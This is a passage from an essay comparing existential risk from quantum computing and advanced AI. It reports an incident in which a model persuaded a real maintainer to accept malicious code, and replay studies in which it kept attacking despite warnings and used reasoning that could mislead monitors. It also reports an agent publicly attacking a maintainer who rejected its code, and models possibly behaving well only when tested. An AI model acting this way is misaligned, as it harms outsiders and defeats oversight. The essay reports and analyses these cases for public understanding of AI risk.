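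UK AISI accepts that its own choices contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, and nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 had no instructions to deceive anyone, and some of the misconduct occurred in runs with correct instructions.

The attack had the same purpose as a forged software update, but Mythos 5 tried to get its code accepted by persuading a person, without breaking any cryptography.

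### What the replays found

During the test, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether better information would have stopped the attack. On a long task, a model regularly summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The team took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model then continued from the edited summary, while an AI program imitated the responses of the internet.

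After about four of these additions, Mythos 5, when asked directly, usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The reasons it gave were often poor. Most often, it took a file of instructions for Claude in the project as proof that the maintainer was part of the test, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the date was correct. All the invalid reasons the team recorded supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training had favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they didn't have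 enough information about its training to check. Such reasoning can also mislead programs that monitor a model's thoughts, because a harmful action can look innocent if the model explains it as part of a game.

The team then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or fewer, and two never did. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its output described the results it received as fabricated.

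Newer Anthropic models misbehaved much less often than Mythos 5, at rates of 1% or less. But they also more often described the exercise as a possible test of alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. They may have learned to respect the rules or just to recognise a test, and the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

Neither the incident nor the replays show how often models would do this in ordinary use, with the usual filters on and a task that did not involve hacking. A model's written reasoning may also be an unreliable guide to what produced its behaviour. Mythos 5 was trying to complete its operators' task, not pursuing a lasting goal of its own. UK AISI found no attempt to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's systems. The incident is good evidence that a capable model can choose harmful methods nobody asked for, and the replays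 show that it can persist despite clear warnings, but neither is evidence that an AI could overpower humanity.

A milder case happened outside any test. A maintainer of matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force the maintainer to reconsider (Anthropic, 2026).

### The same questions for both technologies

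A quantum computer only carries out the operations its operator gives it, so it cannot choose to deceive anyone. This is the clearest of the differences between quantum computing and advanced AI.

| Question | Quantum computers | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can it pursue goals by itself? | No | Yes, over long tasks, sometimes by methods nobody approved |
| Can people copy it? | Only by building another machine from specialised parts | Yes, by copying a file and running it on suitable processors |
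| Who has access? | A few companies, laboratories and governments, and their cloud customers | Most people with an internet connection, though a few companies control the best models |
| Is there a known defence? | Yes against code-breaking, but installing it takes years | Only partial ones |
| How much warning would there be? | Probably years, though the last steps could be quick or secret | Unclear, and possibly very little |
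| Can it speed up its own development? | Very little so far | Yes, because AI can write software and do research |

Because AI can be copied, it is easier to steal and harder to control than a quantum computer. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. Someone who stole the plans for a quantum computer would still need the refrigerators or lasers, and people to run the machine. If a misaligned AI copied itself to other computers, switching off the original would no longer end the danger.

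*Quantum Technologies and Possible Futures* raises the possibility that quantum computers will never become personal devices, as ordinary computers did, and will remain tools of military and intelligence agencies. Fewer people could then misuse them, but those agencies have the strongest reasons to attack a rival's codes. Governments can restrict access to AI too. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two related models that had already been released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

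After the ability to pursue goals, the most important difference is probably in how people can defend themselves. People defending against a code-breaking quantum computer know which calculation it will perform, and can choose cryptography that this calculation does not break. The new lattice algorithm shows that they may need to revise their choice, but a quantum computer does not change its method in response to a defence. An AI system can react to the people supervising it, and may behave well only when it detects a test. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view that no single existing approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. A combination of approaches might do better, and Christiano hopes that AI itself will help find a solution.

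Quantum engineers also announce their plans years ahead. IBM, for instance, aims to build error-corrected machines by 2029 (Rashid, 2026, *Understanding Quantum Computing and Its Policy Implications*). The first ones may be far too small to break RSA, so a bank can treat such dates as an early warning. Useful warnings about AI are harder to define, because nobody knows which ability would make a model uncontrollable. Even AISI had not expected misconduct as serious as Mythos 5's.

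AI could shorten the warning further by speeding up AI research. If each model helps to design a better one, years of progress could happen in months, although experiments and the supply of chips would still limit the pace. A large quantum computer would not design its successor, though it would give engineers some useful data about materials and errors.

### How likely people think a catastrophe is

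Ord's estimates from 2020, including his 1 in 10 for misaligned AI, are a common starting point. He warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The estimates are now mainly of historical interest because he made them before language models became widely useful.

Surveys collect more opinions but have their own problems. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, half of the AI researchers who answered gave a probability of 5% or more that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The article criticised the framing of this question, which combines two very different outcomes. A separate group of respondents, asked a narrower question about people losing control of AI, gave a higher median of 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely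 than a broader one that includes it, so either the wording influenced the answers or the two groups differed. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that critics have misunderstood its methods and underestimated its reliability.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked more precisely for the probability that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people, or over 800 million, within five years. The answers depended on whether AI in 2030 was still just a capable assistant (slow progress) or could match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks (rapid progress).

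| Median expert forecast of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasts are not estimates of existential risk, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its population. But they also exclude a takeover or permanent dictatorship that killed few people. Assuming rapid progress in AI, the median forecast for a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI.

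Christiano is much more worried about the near future. At the start of his Toronto lectures, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. On a podcast the following week, he said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if the industry did not slow down. He said he was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

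According to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within three years near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps. A steady risk of 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years, so the higher figure reflects that condition, an expectation that the danger will grow, or both.

Christiano has worked on alignment for many years, including at OpenAI and the US government's AI Safety Institute, so his alarm deserves attention. But he is one person, and people who expect disaster from AI are more likely to spend their careers trying to prevent it. His 10% for one year is hard to reconcile with the panel's 1% by 2030, even allowing that a takeover might kill fewer than 800 million people. When well-informed people differ this much, their numbers are better treated as rough expressions of concern than as measurements.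 Forecasters also can't learn from past mistakes about human extinction, as they can with elections.

None of these estimates covers quantum computing separately. In Ord's list, it would presumably fall under other foreseeable risks from human activity, which he put at 1 in 50 in total. Wadhwa and Kop gave no probability for their claim, and The Next Web gave none in its reply.

The examples in earlier sections allow a rough comparison with AI. If quantum technology made a great-power war 5% more likely, it would add about 0.08 percentage points to Ord's total existential risk. If it raised the risk from engineered pandemics by 1%, it would add another 0.03. Together these come to about 0.1 percentage points, or roughly a hundredth of Ord's figure for AI. The 5% and the 1% are assumptions, but fairly generous ones given how weak the evidence is for either effect.

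### If the doubters about AI are right

Many researchers think AI is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. One of their best arguments is that intelligence alone does not give anyone control of the world. An AI needs electricity, chips, factories and, for now, people to maintain them. It would have to defeat armies and governments that were also using AI. Killing everyone would be harder still, because people live on every continent and in many remote places.

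Another argument is that dangerous AI would probably fail many times before it succeeded. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology" that will spread through society over decades, leaving time to find faults and write rules. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The July incident partly supports this argument, because a maintainer rejected the code, security staff stopped the test, and AISI has since tightened controls on internet access. But AISI also says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

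Doubters also point out that losing control of AI would require a long chain of events, and that the best evidence covers only the early ones. No AI system has shown that it can keep a secret goal for years, escape its developers and survive attempts to shut it down. Those who are worried reply that waiting for such a demonstration could be fatal, but on its own this reply would justify fear of almost any powerful technology.

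Some critics think talk of existential risk distracts from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a researcher who read thousands of survey answers concludes that AI researchers' worries are more varied, immediate and social than talk of extinction suggests. But someone can worry more about unfair hiring software and still give extinction a 5% chance, so this finding doesn't show that researchers think extinction is impossible.

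If the doubters are right, AI could not cause an existential catastrophe by itself, and its sharpest contrast with quantum computing would disappear. Both could still make a nuclear war or a pandemic more likely. The two risks could also be closer in size. If the existential risk from AI were 1 in 1,000, it would be about the same as the generous figure for quantum computing above, most of which comes from war and so would not fall with the AI estimate.

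Even without causing extinction, AI would probably do more damage than quantum computing. The median expert in the 2026 survey gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost at least $100 billion. The median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $70 billion if AI progresses rapidly and $46 billion if it progresses slowly. AI can contribute to these harms through systems people already use, without superintelligence or a misaligned goal.

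The arguments of those who doubt that AI is an existential risk also apply to quantum computers, and most are stronger there. Code-breaking does not provide factories, soldiers or control of a power station, and engineers would have time to respond to the damage. Quantum computers have no equivalent of an AI that might learn to hide its behaviour from its supervisors. Someone who finds the case for AI takeover too speculative should therefore find the case for existential risk from quantum computing weaker still, although a mistaken fear of a rival's technology could still start a war.
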